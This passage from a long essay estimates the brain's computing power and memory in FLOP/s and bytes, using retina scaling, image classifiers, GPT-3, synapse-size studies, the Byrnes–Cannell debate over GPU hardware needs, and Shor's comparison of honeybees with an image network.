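Sandberg also made an estimate from the spikes that pass between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting such events is a poor way to measure computation, because the same amount of switching can do very different amounts of useful work depending on how the parts are arranged. Another commenter, Paul Hughes, suggested that protein structures inside neurons might compute too, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his method already included any such mechanism, since he had estimated the computing power needed to do what the whole retina does. This is the functional method's main advantage over counting synapses. But the method extends to the rest of the brain only if the retina is typical, and Moravec conceded that it isn't. Evolution may have packed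 more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, which would make his total too high. The retina must also be thin and transparent, however, and the rest of the brain may have better designs because it lacks that constraint, which would make his total too low.

### What each scaling rule gives

Carlsmith worked the calculation through for several measures of size, always starting from Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second for the retina.

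| Scale by | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Estimates of the number of neurons in the retina vary depending on whether they include the light-sensitive cells, which are most of its 100 million. The variation in volume estimates is more surprising, because a retina is easy to measure. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square, and later gave its weight as 0.02 grams. Sarpeshkar used an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which works out to 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure.

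Geometry suggests that both figures are wrong. An eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its entire surface is about 1,800 square millimetres, which is less than the area Sarpeshkar gives for the retina alone. The retina lines a little over half of that surface, or about 1,000 square millimetres. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, its volume is 0.16 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain about 10,000 times as large. With this volume, Moravec's rule gives about 10^13 instructions per second. Justifying 10^14 requires scaling by the number of synapses instead of by volume.

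These ratios don't account for some differences between the retina and the brain. The retina learns less, has fewer connections per cell and sends signals almost entirely in one direction, whereas much of the brain's circuitry loops back on itself. These differences don't clearly mean that brain tissue takes more computing power to match, and several retina specialists Carlsmith asked were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

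### Copying the retina's signals

Newer models of the retina give far higher numbers. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the spikes of ganglion cells in salamander retinas exposed to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the retina's own consistency of 0.8. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second.

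Predicting the responses of more cells adds little computation, because the cells can share all but the last layer of the network. Carlsmith calculates that 2,500 cells would take 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 each. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, each takes around 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, 200 times as much, because fewer cells share the network. A 2017 model of primate cells by Batty and colleagues takes about 10^8 FLOP/s if it predicts only one cell. For a million ganglion cells, the two models would take 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, and applying the scaling factors in the table gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

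These models need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's programs, but they predict when each cell will fire, whereas his programs only extract edges and motion. Including the functions Moravec left out would raise his estimate somewhat, but Carlsmith finds an increase of four or five orders of magnitude surprising. He also points to image classifiers, which process larger pictures than the salamander model does, in colour, and identify the objects in them with about half the computation. He treats the high figures as weak evidence. The models behind them resemble the perfect console emulator in Byrnes's example, which needs far more computing power than a program that merely plays the same games.

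### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is a larger region and closer to what people mean by thinking. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's top five guesses include the right label about 95 per cent of the time, which at least one person has roughly matched. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image, so at the human pace of ten images a second it needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

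Carlsmith roughly estimates that the visual cortex has 10^9 to 10^10 neurons, or 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's total. If the visual cortex only classified images, matching the whole brain would take 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. A more cautious estimate assumes that the network does only the work of V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, which has 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons. That gives 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

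Some evidence suggests that the network and the cortex do similar things. Cadena and colleagues used a network trained to classify images to predict the activity of monkey V1 neurons, and it accounted for 52 per cent of the variation that the images could explain. A network trained directly on the recordings did no better. But the images could explain more than 15 per cent of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons, and the average in that half was 28 per cent. The classifier therefore accounted for only about a seventh of the total variation in even these more responsive neurons.

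Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects other tasks. In mice, V1 activity also varies with the animal's movements and with its estimate of where it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in the missing steps of an interrupted motion. The visual system also has to place objects in three-dimensional space and predict what they will do, which a classifier doesn't do.

The estimate therefore needs two more numbers:

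FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s of the classifier × extra cost of human-level performance ÷ (region's share of the brain × share of the region's work that the task takes up)

Nobody has measured how much of the visual cortex's work goes to classification, or how much more computation software would need to match people at it. Carlsmith suggests that the share of a region's spikes or signalling energy that a task causes might be a loose guide to the first. If classification takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex's work and matching people would take ten times the computation, the total rises a thousandfold, from 10^11–10^12 to 10^14–10^15.

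It is hard to judge how much more computing power human-level performance would need, because the standard test covers only 1,000 kinds of object. People can recognise far more, and can also pick out an individual object, such as a particular mug. When researchers tested networks on ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs designed to remove regularities that help networks, performance fell by 40 to 45 per cent. However, networks did better than people when both saw ordinary images for only a fifth of a second. Carlsmith concludes that the visual cortex gives weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes the same kind of comparison, but says that it gives no sharp bounds and can't show whether an algorithm needing much less computing power exists.

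An estimate made in this way falls whenever programmers find an algorithm that does the same job with less computation, and rises when they make the program do more of what the brain region does. For example, ResNet-152, the older network mentioned earlier, takes about 10^10 FLOP per image, ten times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it for this calculation would have made the estimate of the brain's computing power ten times as high.

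### GPT-3 and the language areas

Language models make it possible to try the method on abilities that only humans have. The comparison below uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which later models have far surpassed. It has 175 billion parameters and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Byrnes brought GPT-3 into *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* to answer Jacob Cannell, who had criticised a draft. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell held that the brain saves computation by spreading its knowledge over a huge number of synapses, and that a program which stored the same knowledge compactly would have to compute more. If so, Byrnes reasoned, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He took 10^14 FLOP/s for the cortex, guessed that 10 per cent of it does the same kind of linguistic and conceptual work as GPT-3,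 and allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought:

10^14 FLOP/s × 0.1 × 0.3 seconds = 3 × 10^12 FLOP

For GPT-3 he counted one forward pass, which produces a token, and one backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and is needed only for learning. He estimated that the two together take 3 × 10^11 FLOP. By that count GPT-3 was ten times as efficient as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implied.

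Cannell replied that the two passes take more computation. He counted two FLOP per parameter for each pass, rounded GPT-3 up to 200 billion parameters, and got 8 × 10^11. This is slightly low because it undercounts the backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter takes two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it calculates corrections both for the signals between layers and for the parameters themselves. (The rule of thumb that learning doubles the computation needed to run a network treats the two passes as equal.) At six FLOP per parameter, the total for one token is about 10^12, and Byrnes's tenfold gap shrinks to threefold. Byrnes's figure of 3 × 10^11 is about right for the forward pass alone.

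A threefold gap is too small to settle the argument, because the figure for the brain is uncertain by much more than a factor of three. Cannell also did the calculation with 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. With that figure, the language areas use 3 × 10^11 FLOP per thought, and GPT-3 needs about three times as much.

The same numbers give an estimate of the brain's computing power. At one token every 0.3 seconds, roughly the pace of speech, GPT-3 needs about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to run and 3.5 × 10^12 if it also learns from every token. If 10 per cent of the cortex does the same job, the estimate for the whole cortex is 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The 10 per cent is Byrnes's rough total for several areas, including parts of the temporal lobes and the prefrontal cortex. He thinks the true share could be larger, since almost every part of the cortex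 probably holds something that a language model also knows. A larger share would lower the estimate.

It is also disputed whether the software and the brain region do the same job. Cannell cites brain-imaging studies that found similarities between activity in language models and in people's language areas, and concludes that both perform mostly the same computations. Byrnes doubts that such studies can show this. He imagines scientists who know only simple neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, studying a visual cortex that works in a more specialised way. They would find similar features at similar stages in both and wrongly conclude that the cortex was one of these simple networks.

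GPT-3 also does both more and less than a person's language areas. Byrnes guesses that it holds a hundred times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like as any human does, so part of its size goes to storing knowledge that no single brain has. Yet it reasons much less reliably than an educated adult. If another model replaces GPT-3 in the comparison, the estimate for the cortex changes in proportion to the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on most standard tests with 13 billion parameters. Using it instead of GPT-3 lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Using a larger model that reasons better would raise it again.

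All these figures cover only arithmetic, not reading from memory. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, and a computer serving a single user has to read all of them for every token. At one token every 0.3 seconds, it has to read about 1.2 terabytes per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes considers sufficient for AGI, can read only about 1 terabyte per second, although the arithmetic would use less than 2 per cent of its computing capacity.

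## Converting synapses into parameters and memory

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a human brain has 10^14 synapses or more. To compare them, one has to decide how many parameters a synapse is worth and how much memory it takes to store one:

parameters = synapses × parameters per synapse

memory in bytes = synapses × bits per synapse ÷ 8

The usual rule is one parameter per synapse. By this rule, a brain with 10^14 synapses, the count Byrnes prefers, has 10^14 parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. At one byte each, they take up 100 terabytes.

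Beepower is a half-joking unit equal to a billion parameters, because a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses. GPT-3 is a 175-bee model, which puts it near a hedgehog or a quail on this scale. The human cortex, with 1.4 × 10^14 synapses, equals 140,000 bees, or a few beehives. The unit is imprecise because the estimate of a billion synapses comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the bee's mushroom bodies, which help insects learn smells, by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure for the human brain.

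### How much one synapse can hold

The best argument for the one-to-one rule is that a synapse seems to have about as many distinguishable strengths as a compressed parameter has values. The main evidence comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). The study used electron-microscope images of a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, to measure the spines on which most of the synapses there sit. Larger spines carry stronger synapses, so spine size can be used to estimate strength.

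Occasionally a nerve fibre makes two synapses onto the same dendrite. Both receive the same signals and should end up equally strong, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The researchers found ten such pairs and added seven from two other animals. The typical spread within a pair was about 8 per cent of the pair's average size, while the largest spines in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. That range can hold about 26 distinguishable sizes, each some 17 per cent larger than the last. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26) = 4.7 bits.

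The number of sizes depends on how reliably an observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart. Bartol and colleagues required 69 per cent accuracy; requiring 76 per cent gave them 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used a different method and found 24 sizes. They calculated 4.6 bits if all the sizes are equally common, and 4.1 bits with the frequencies they observed. The second study is hardly independent confirmation, because it used the same block of tissue, and ten pairs from one part of a rat's brain are little evidence about the human cortex. But doubling or halving the number of sizes would change the result by only one bit.

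A synapse reaches this precision slowly. If it releases neurotransmitter for only one spike in ten, it must average about 1,300 spikes to reduce the noise to 8 per cent, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. The 4.7 bits therefore describe a setting that builds up slowly, and a single spike conveys much less information.

Cannell reports in *Brain Efficiency* that training an artificial network seems to need about 5 to 8 bits per parameter, and that a trained network can run with far fewer. A synapse with 4 to 5 bits looks roughly comparable to a parameter. However, the number of bits a parameter occupies differs from the amount of knowledge it holds, and researchers have measured the two separately.

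Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested factual knowledge, using statements that link a thing, a property and a value, such as "France, capital, Paris". The models stored 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up 8 bits of memory. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

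Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on a brain. The 4.7 bits correspond to the space a parameter takes up, and the knowledge stored per synapse could be much lower, as it is in a model that stores 2 bits of knowledge in every 8 bits of memory. It also isn't clear that one can multiply a figure for one synapse by the number of synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that recalls a whole pattern from part of it, and finds that synapses interact synergistically, meaning that a group of them can hold information that none holds alone.

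### How much an adult has stored

At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 synapses could hold 59 terabytes. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an adult has stored no more than about 10 gigabytes, or 0.001 bits per synapse.

He starts from GPT-3, whose parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. He guesses that they could be compressed to 100 gigabytes without losing much. He then divides by 100, because he thinks GPT-3 knows a hundred times as much as a person, which leaves 1 gigabyte for the 10 per cent of the cortex that does similar work. The whole cortex would then hold 10 gigabytes.

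The measurements of language models support his figure for compression. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 can hold 44 to 79 gigabytes, slightly less than he assumed. His division by 100 is much harder to check. If GPT-3 knew only as much as one person, the division would be unnecessary and his estimate would be 1 terabyte, or 0.08 bits per synapse. That is still only about a sixtieth of the figure from synapse sizes.

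The final step assumes that the rest of the cortex stores information as densely as the language areas do. Byrnes answers the objection that seeing, hearing and moving need far more storage by pointing to programs that already recognised speech, analysed images and controlled robots at least decently. He believes each program could be compressed to less than a gigabyte. But "decently" is a lower standard than human performance. One commenter complained that the argument assumes its conclusion, because the capacity needed to match people is the hardest part of the question.

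Byrnes also checks the total against how much a person could store over 25 years. At 100 bits per second, a rate he suspects is too high, this comes to 8 × 10^10 bits, or 10 gigabytes. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that a learner needs to store at least its history of observations, and that the capacity of the synapses, at about 5 bits each, roughly equals a lifetime of compressed sensory input. With 10^14 synapses and 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), this would mean storing 500,000 bits per second, 5,000 times Byrnes's rate. People forget most of what they see, so Byrnes's rate seems closer to what an adult can recall, though Cannell's may be closer to the storage the brain needs while learning.

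In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, or 0.01 bits per synapse, because a commenter reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text would take up about 3 gigabytes if well compressed, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and may have remembered details of the pages as well. Peek's case is much stronger evidence of how much a brain can hold than of how much an AGI needs, because people can do science without memorising so much.

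Byrnes says the correction has little effect on his other conclusions because he had already left a wide margin. But it matters for his claim that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 would probably be enough, since the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how much memory 10^14 synapses need under different assumptions, and how many of these cards that would take.

| Assumption | Bits per synapse | Total memory | RTX 4090 cards | B200 cards |
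|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 0.001 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 0.01 | 100 GB | 5 | 1 |
| Bartol and colleagues' synapse sizes | 4.7 | 59 TB | 2,400 | about 300 |
| One byte per synapse | 8 | 100 TB | 4,200 | over 500 |
| One 16-bit parameter per synapse | 16 | 200 TB | 8,300 | over 1,000 |

The most important choice in the conversion, by far, is whether to count what the synapses could hold or what the person has learned. Byrnes admits that he was careless about this difference in his original argument. He gives the example of a language model with 10^11 parameters trained on a single token, which has enormous capacity but almost no useful content.

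He now thinks the spare capacity has a purpose. The cortex may use it to track a vast number of guesses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case enough evidence accumulates to believe a few of them. Once learning is finished, the rejected guesses are just noise, so a program could drop them. AI developers do something similar when they train a large model and then compress it or train a smaller one to imitate it. This often works better than training a small model from scratch.

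### Why a brain may need many synapses for each bit

If the brain holds 100 gigabytes or less, its synapses have about 600 times as much capacity as it needs. One reason is that brains cannot reuse a synaptic weight in several places. A typical image-recognition network learns to detect edges once and applies the same parameters at every position in the picture. The primary visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns of cells, each of which handles a small patch of the view and must learn to detect edges for itself. If 100,000 columns each used 1,000 synapses for the same detector, they would need 10^8 synapses to hold what a program holds in 1,000 parameters. But the visual cortex makes up only 18 per cent of the neocortex, which forms most of the human cortex, and Byrnes has no equally simple explanation for most of the rest.

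His broader explanation is that synapses compute as well as store information. A computer can store a number in one place and fetch it for a thousand calculations. A brain calculates at the synapse, so it may need a thousand synapses to use one piece of information in a thousand calculations.

A single connection may also require several synapses. In one model Byrnes discusses, about ten neighbouring synapses must be active at once to trigger a spike in a dendrite, so each connection uses about ten synapses. If ten neighbouring groups of neurons repeat the connection, it uses about a hundred. Some of this duplication may be there because synapses often fail and neurons die. Byrnes also thinks some synapses are innate and store nothing learned, but he expects this to change the estimate by less than a factor of two.

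These explanations are plausible, but none is backed by a measurement. They also affect a hardware estimate differently. A computer doesn't need spare copies to guard against dying cells, but it may well need extra copies to do many calculations at once, because a program that stores each fact only once has to fetch it from the same place every time.

### Whether compact storage would be too slow

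Cannell focused on this in his reply in the comments. He agreed that the brain probably contains far less than 10^14 bytes of information, but argued that efficient circuits are never compact. His example is a program that stores a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can hold the scene, but the computer has to use every parameter to work out what is at a single point. A tree-shaped index takes much more memory, but the computer can find the point in a few steps.

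He also argued that a graphics card would run a brain-sized network far below its advertised speed. The RTX 4090 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s or more only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, in which every entry is used in the calculation. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, because each neuron connects to few of the others. Cannell estimates that 10^14 synapses would fill a table of at least 10^15 entries. Updating the whole table 100 times per second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The zeros account for a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of a hundred comes from updating every connection at every time step, which also inflates some mechanistic estimates.

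Memory bandwidth is a separate obstacle, because a card that runs only one copy of a network can't fetch a parameter once and use it for many copies. Cannell allows one byte for each operation:

10^14 operations per second × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes per second

The RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes per second, so one copy would need the bandwidth of 100 cards to meet Cannell's figure. At the lower end of Byrnes's range, 10^13 synaptic events per second, it would need ten. A B200 fetches about eight times as fast, so 12 or 13 B200s would meet Cannell's figure.

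But if every synapse has to be stored, memory capacity is a much tighter limit than bandwidth. Storing 10^14 one-byte weights takes 4,200 RTX 4090s, which together can fetch about 40 times as many bytes per second as Cannell's estimate requires. A commenter who designs AI chips reached a similar conclusion for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times per second, and calculated that 17 cards could do the arithmetic at full speed. But storing the connections at one byte each takes 68 terabytes, or 850 cards with 80 gigabytes each. He estimated that a suitable machine would cost perhaps $50 million, which he thought AI companies could easily afford.

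A memory requirement like this raises the price of the first copy more than the price of each additional one. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a single graphics card from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 cards could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once. That averages about one card per copy, but running even one copy would take all the cards, so nobody could do it at home.

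The saving depends on how much the copies can share. In a later discussion of language models, collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell notes that each running copy keeps its own record of the text it is working on. If each record takes a terabyte, 1,000 copies need 1,000 terabytes for the records alone. Copies that learned from their own experience would also need memory to store their own changes to the parameters.

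Byrnes answers that an AGI doesn't need to store the brain's synapses individually. If its knowledge fits into 10 gigabytes, a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes per second can read all of it 100 times per second. With his later limit of 100 gigabytes, the same bandwidth allows ten reads per second. The knowledge would then have to be spread over several cards, but these would also add bandwidth.

He doubts that thinking requires even this much reading. A person may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a drawing a friend made years ago, but remember the drawing as soon as the friend mentions it. If the brain searched its whole memory several times per second, it would have found the drawing without help. Most memories therefore seem to stay unused until something prompts them, and a program organised this way could leave most of its memory unread at any moment.

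Cannell claims that compact storage requires extra computation. Byrnes responds with his comparison of GPT-3 and the brain's language areas, which by his estimate use roughly equal amounts of computation. If the two do comparable work, this is decent evidence against a penalty of several orders of magnitude. However, the comparison counts only arithmetic, and Cannell's objection is partly about fetching data. Byrnes lists a mistake about memory as one of the most likely ways his conclusion could be wrong, in which case an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

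### Trading parameters for experience

Cannell's other explanation for the brain's size is that people have too little time to learn. The compute needed to train a network grows with both its size and the number of training examples, so the same compute can train a large network on few examples or a small one on many. Cannell argues that performance depends mostly on the total compute and much less on that choice. A larger network does more computation for each example and learns more from it.

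On this view, brains and language models have adapted to different shortages. A brain can easily add synapses but gathers experience slowly. AI companies have plenty of text but little GPU memory, so they train smaller networks for longer. Cannell estimates that GPT-3's training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^11 tokens at six FLOP per parameter for each token. A person reading 250 words per minute, day and night for 80 years, would cover about 10^10 words, less than a twentieth as many.

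Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made much the same argument. In a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, he said that the brain has about 10^14 synapses but a person lives for only about 10^9 seconds, which leaves 100,000 synapses to adjust for every second of life. GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on nearly two tokens per parameter. In 2023 Hinton added that language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet stored far more facts than any one person knows. He suggested that their training method, which passes corrections backwards through the network, may be better than the brain's own method at storing knowledge in few connections.

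If Hinton is right, the one-to-one rule overstates how many parameters an AI needs to store what a person knows. The rule may still be a reasonable guide for an AI that has to learn as quickly as a person from equally little experience, but only if having more parameters helps a learner get by with fewer examples.

Byrnes accepts that the brain's size partly explains why people learn from so little data, but doubts that it is the main reason. Some people argue that, by the scaling rules for language models, a network as large as the brain should ideally train for millions of years, and that humans stop early only because they die. Byrnes replies that the brain's capacity is probably much smaller than this argument requires, that people's skills level off in a way that doesn't fit the argument well, and that the cortex probably learns by a different kind of algorithm, to which the scaling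 rules may not apply.

The experiments on memorisation partly support him. Morris and colleagues found that language models memorise their training data until their capacity is full, and only then begin to generalise. If brains followed that pattern, a brain with more than enough capacity to store everything it ever saw should remember well but generalise poorly, which is nearly the opposite of how most people learn. A larger network may still learn more from each example, but the brain probably also relies on a learning method that today's language models lack.

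The trade also has a lower limit, because a network cannot hold more than a few bits per parameter, however long it trains. At 2 bits each, even Byrnes's 10 gigabytes would need 4 × 10^10 parameters, and 100 gigabytes would need 4 × 10^11. Both numbers are far below 10^14, but they cover only what an adult already knows, and Byrnes considers it essential for an AGI to keep learning while it works. He expects the extra memory traffic to be small, because he guesses that fewer than 1 per cent of the brain's synaptic events involve updating its many unproven hypotheses. But an AGI that learned this way would still have to store those hypotheses.

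## Testing the conversion on insect brains

Insects allow a modest test of the conversion from brains to FLOP/s, which nobody can test directly on humans because no program does everything a person does. If the conversion is sound, a program with as much computing power as a honeybee's brain should be able to do roughly what a honeybee does. If a program can do this with far less, the conversion probably also overstates what a human-level AI needs.

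Cotra relied on this idea in her forecasts. She claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*

### A bee against an image network

Shor needed a task that researchers had already given to both bees and programs. She chose few-shot classification, in which the learner sees one or a few examples of each category and then sorts new pictures.

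For the bees she used a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, then flew through a small hole and saw four more pictures on a distant wall. Each picture had a tube beside it, but only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days each bee collected about 80 rewards for choosing the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then changed the pictures so that none was identical to the sample but one belonged to the same category (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). Although nobody had trained the bees to sort by category, they chose that picture about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

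The bees also scored about 60 per cent when one of the pictures was identical to the sample, which is a much easier task. Shor suspects that their eyesight limited their scores. She estimates that a bee choosing from that distance saw each picture at only about 20 by 20 pixels.

The program was a small image network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It was given one example from each of five categories, then sorted new pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 72.8 per cent accuracy. The bees had only four options, which is easier, and Shor calculated that their 60 per cent would correspond to about 55 per cent with five. But two of the bees' categories were flowers that looked very similar, which made their task harder. Shor chose this network because its score was the closest to the bees'. Others on the same list reached about 90 per cent.

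To estimate the bee's computing power, Shor used Carlsmith's mechanistic method with his middle values, and assumed that bee neurons work like human ones:

10^9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s

10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s each to decide when to fire = 10^10 FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning, contain about a third of its neurons, so she assigned a third of the total, or 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, to the task. A bee that takes five seconds to choose uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP. She estimated that the network uses 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture, which makes the bee's brain 1,000 times less efficient.

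Applying the same factor to people would lower Carlsmith's range for the human brain from 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s to 10^10–10^14 FLOP/s. In Cotra's model, this moved the median date for an AI that transforms the economy from about 2050 to 2035, though Shor thought the evidence justified a shift only to about 2045. She still considered the result mild support for biological anchors, the practice of using quantities from biology to guess what an AI needs, because estimates of brain compute are already uncertain by a factor of about 100. That standard is generous, because a method that can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 is too imprecise to show whether a human-level AI needs one graphics card or a large cluster.

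### Checking the factor of 1,000

The factor depends on several guesses, and the weakest is that a bee takes five seconds to choose. Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a choice took. Shor calculated from the length of their test sessions that a whole visit to the maze lasted at most 30 seconds, and picked five seconds for the choice "somewhat arbitrarily". If a bee decides in half a second, it uses 2 × 10^9 FLOP and the factor falls to 100.

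Shor's figure for the network is probably much too low. She scaled it from ResNet-18, a better-known network, by the number of layers and pixels, and said she did not know how to calculate it directly. But Lee and colleagues' network has wider layers than ResNet-18 and keeps the picture at full size for longer. It has four blocks of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels. Multiplying these out for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives about 5 × 10^8 multiply-and-add steps, or 10^9 FLOP, which is 50 times Shor's figure.

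| Assumptions | Bee, FLOP per choice | Network, FLOP per picture | Bee ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 | 1,000 |
| Half a second per choice | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^7 | 100 |
| Network's layers counted directly | 2 × 10^10 | 10^9 | 20 |
| Both changes | 2 × 10^9 | 10^9 | 2 |

The comparison also includes only one picture for the network, while the bee has to look at the sample and four candidates. If the network processes all five, it uses 5 × 10^9 FLOP. With both other changes as well, the bee uses less than half as much computation as the network.

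The estimate for the bee is uncertain too. Using the low and high ends of Carlsmith's ranges instead of the middle values puts its brain anywhere from 2 × 10^8 to 10^12 FLOP/s, nearly two orders of magnitude either way. One commenter on the study thought that compressing the network after training could cut its computation by a factor of ten or more with little loss of accuracy, which would again favour the network. The evidence is therefore compatible with bees and image networks being equally efficient, and it weakly supports the view that brains waste most of their computing power.

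Shor raised most of the other objections to this comparison herself. While doing the task, a bee is also flying, steering and keeping track of where it is, whereas the network only classifies pictures. Lee and colleagues optimised their network for few-shot classification, while Zhang and colleagues trained their bees only to match identical pictures. The bees also needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks than the network. Evolution may have built useful knowledge about flowers and plants into their brains, but nobody knows how much.

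The study appeared online under the username guicost, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments. He argued that a bee may sometimes know the right answer and fly elsewhere because it wants something else, so a bee that can classify with 90 per cent accuracy might score only 60 per cent. He also argued that a program built for one narrow task should beat an animal that evolved to do many. An AI able to transform the economy would need broader abilities than an image classifier, so it would gain less from specialising. His "rough guess" was that such an AI would need 20 times less computation than a human brain, not 1,000 times less. He gave no calculation for this number, but he seems right that the factor should be smaller than 1,000.

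### What bees do with a million neurons

Bees can learn much more than the matching task. Shor reviews earlier experiments in which bees learned to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones with about 85 per cent accuracy, and others in which they learned to distinguish paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. In another experiment bees learned to tell human faces apart, though each bee needed dozens of choices to do reasonably well. That experiment used the same photographs throughout, so the bees may have remembered particular images without recognising the people in them.

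*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) adds that bees can sort patterns by a shared feature, learn some abstract concepts and solve counting tasks. Bumblebees count by inspecting items one at a time, which suggests that they make up for a small brain by taking more time and moving around.

MaBouDi and colleagues built a model of bee vision. The simulated bee moves sideways past a pattern and takes five overlapping snapshots. Its eye has 5,625 light sensors, which feed successive layers of 625, 250 and 50 cells. Each of the last 50 cells combines signals from five moments of the scan, delayed so that they arrive together. The cell therefore responds to a particular movement, such as a tilted bar sweeping across the view. The model learned most of this wiring by scanning pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without reward.

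The researchers then added a simple version of the mushroom bodies and trained it with rewards and punishments to distinguish a plus sign from a multiplication sign. Each of 20 simulated bees saw each pattern 100 times. They did best when they scanned only the lower half or one corner of the pattern from close up, at normal flying speed. Real bumblebees also scan the lower half. The bees in the maze of Zhang and colleagues had to choose from a distance, so they may have had little chance to scan this way.

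Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, says in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* that the study determined the minimum number of neurons needed for hard visual tasks, including recognising human faces. But a working model shows only that its number of neurons is enough, and fewer might also work. The more useful result is that movement can replace hardware, so a computing requirement inferred from an animal's behaviour depends on how long the animal can look and whether it can move. A program that has to sort a single still picture may need more computation for the same accuracy.

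### Running a fly's wiring on a computer

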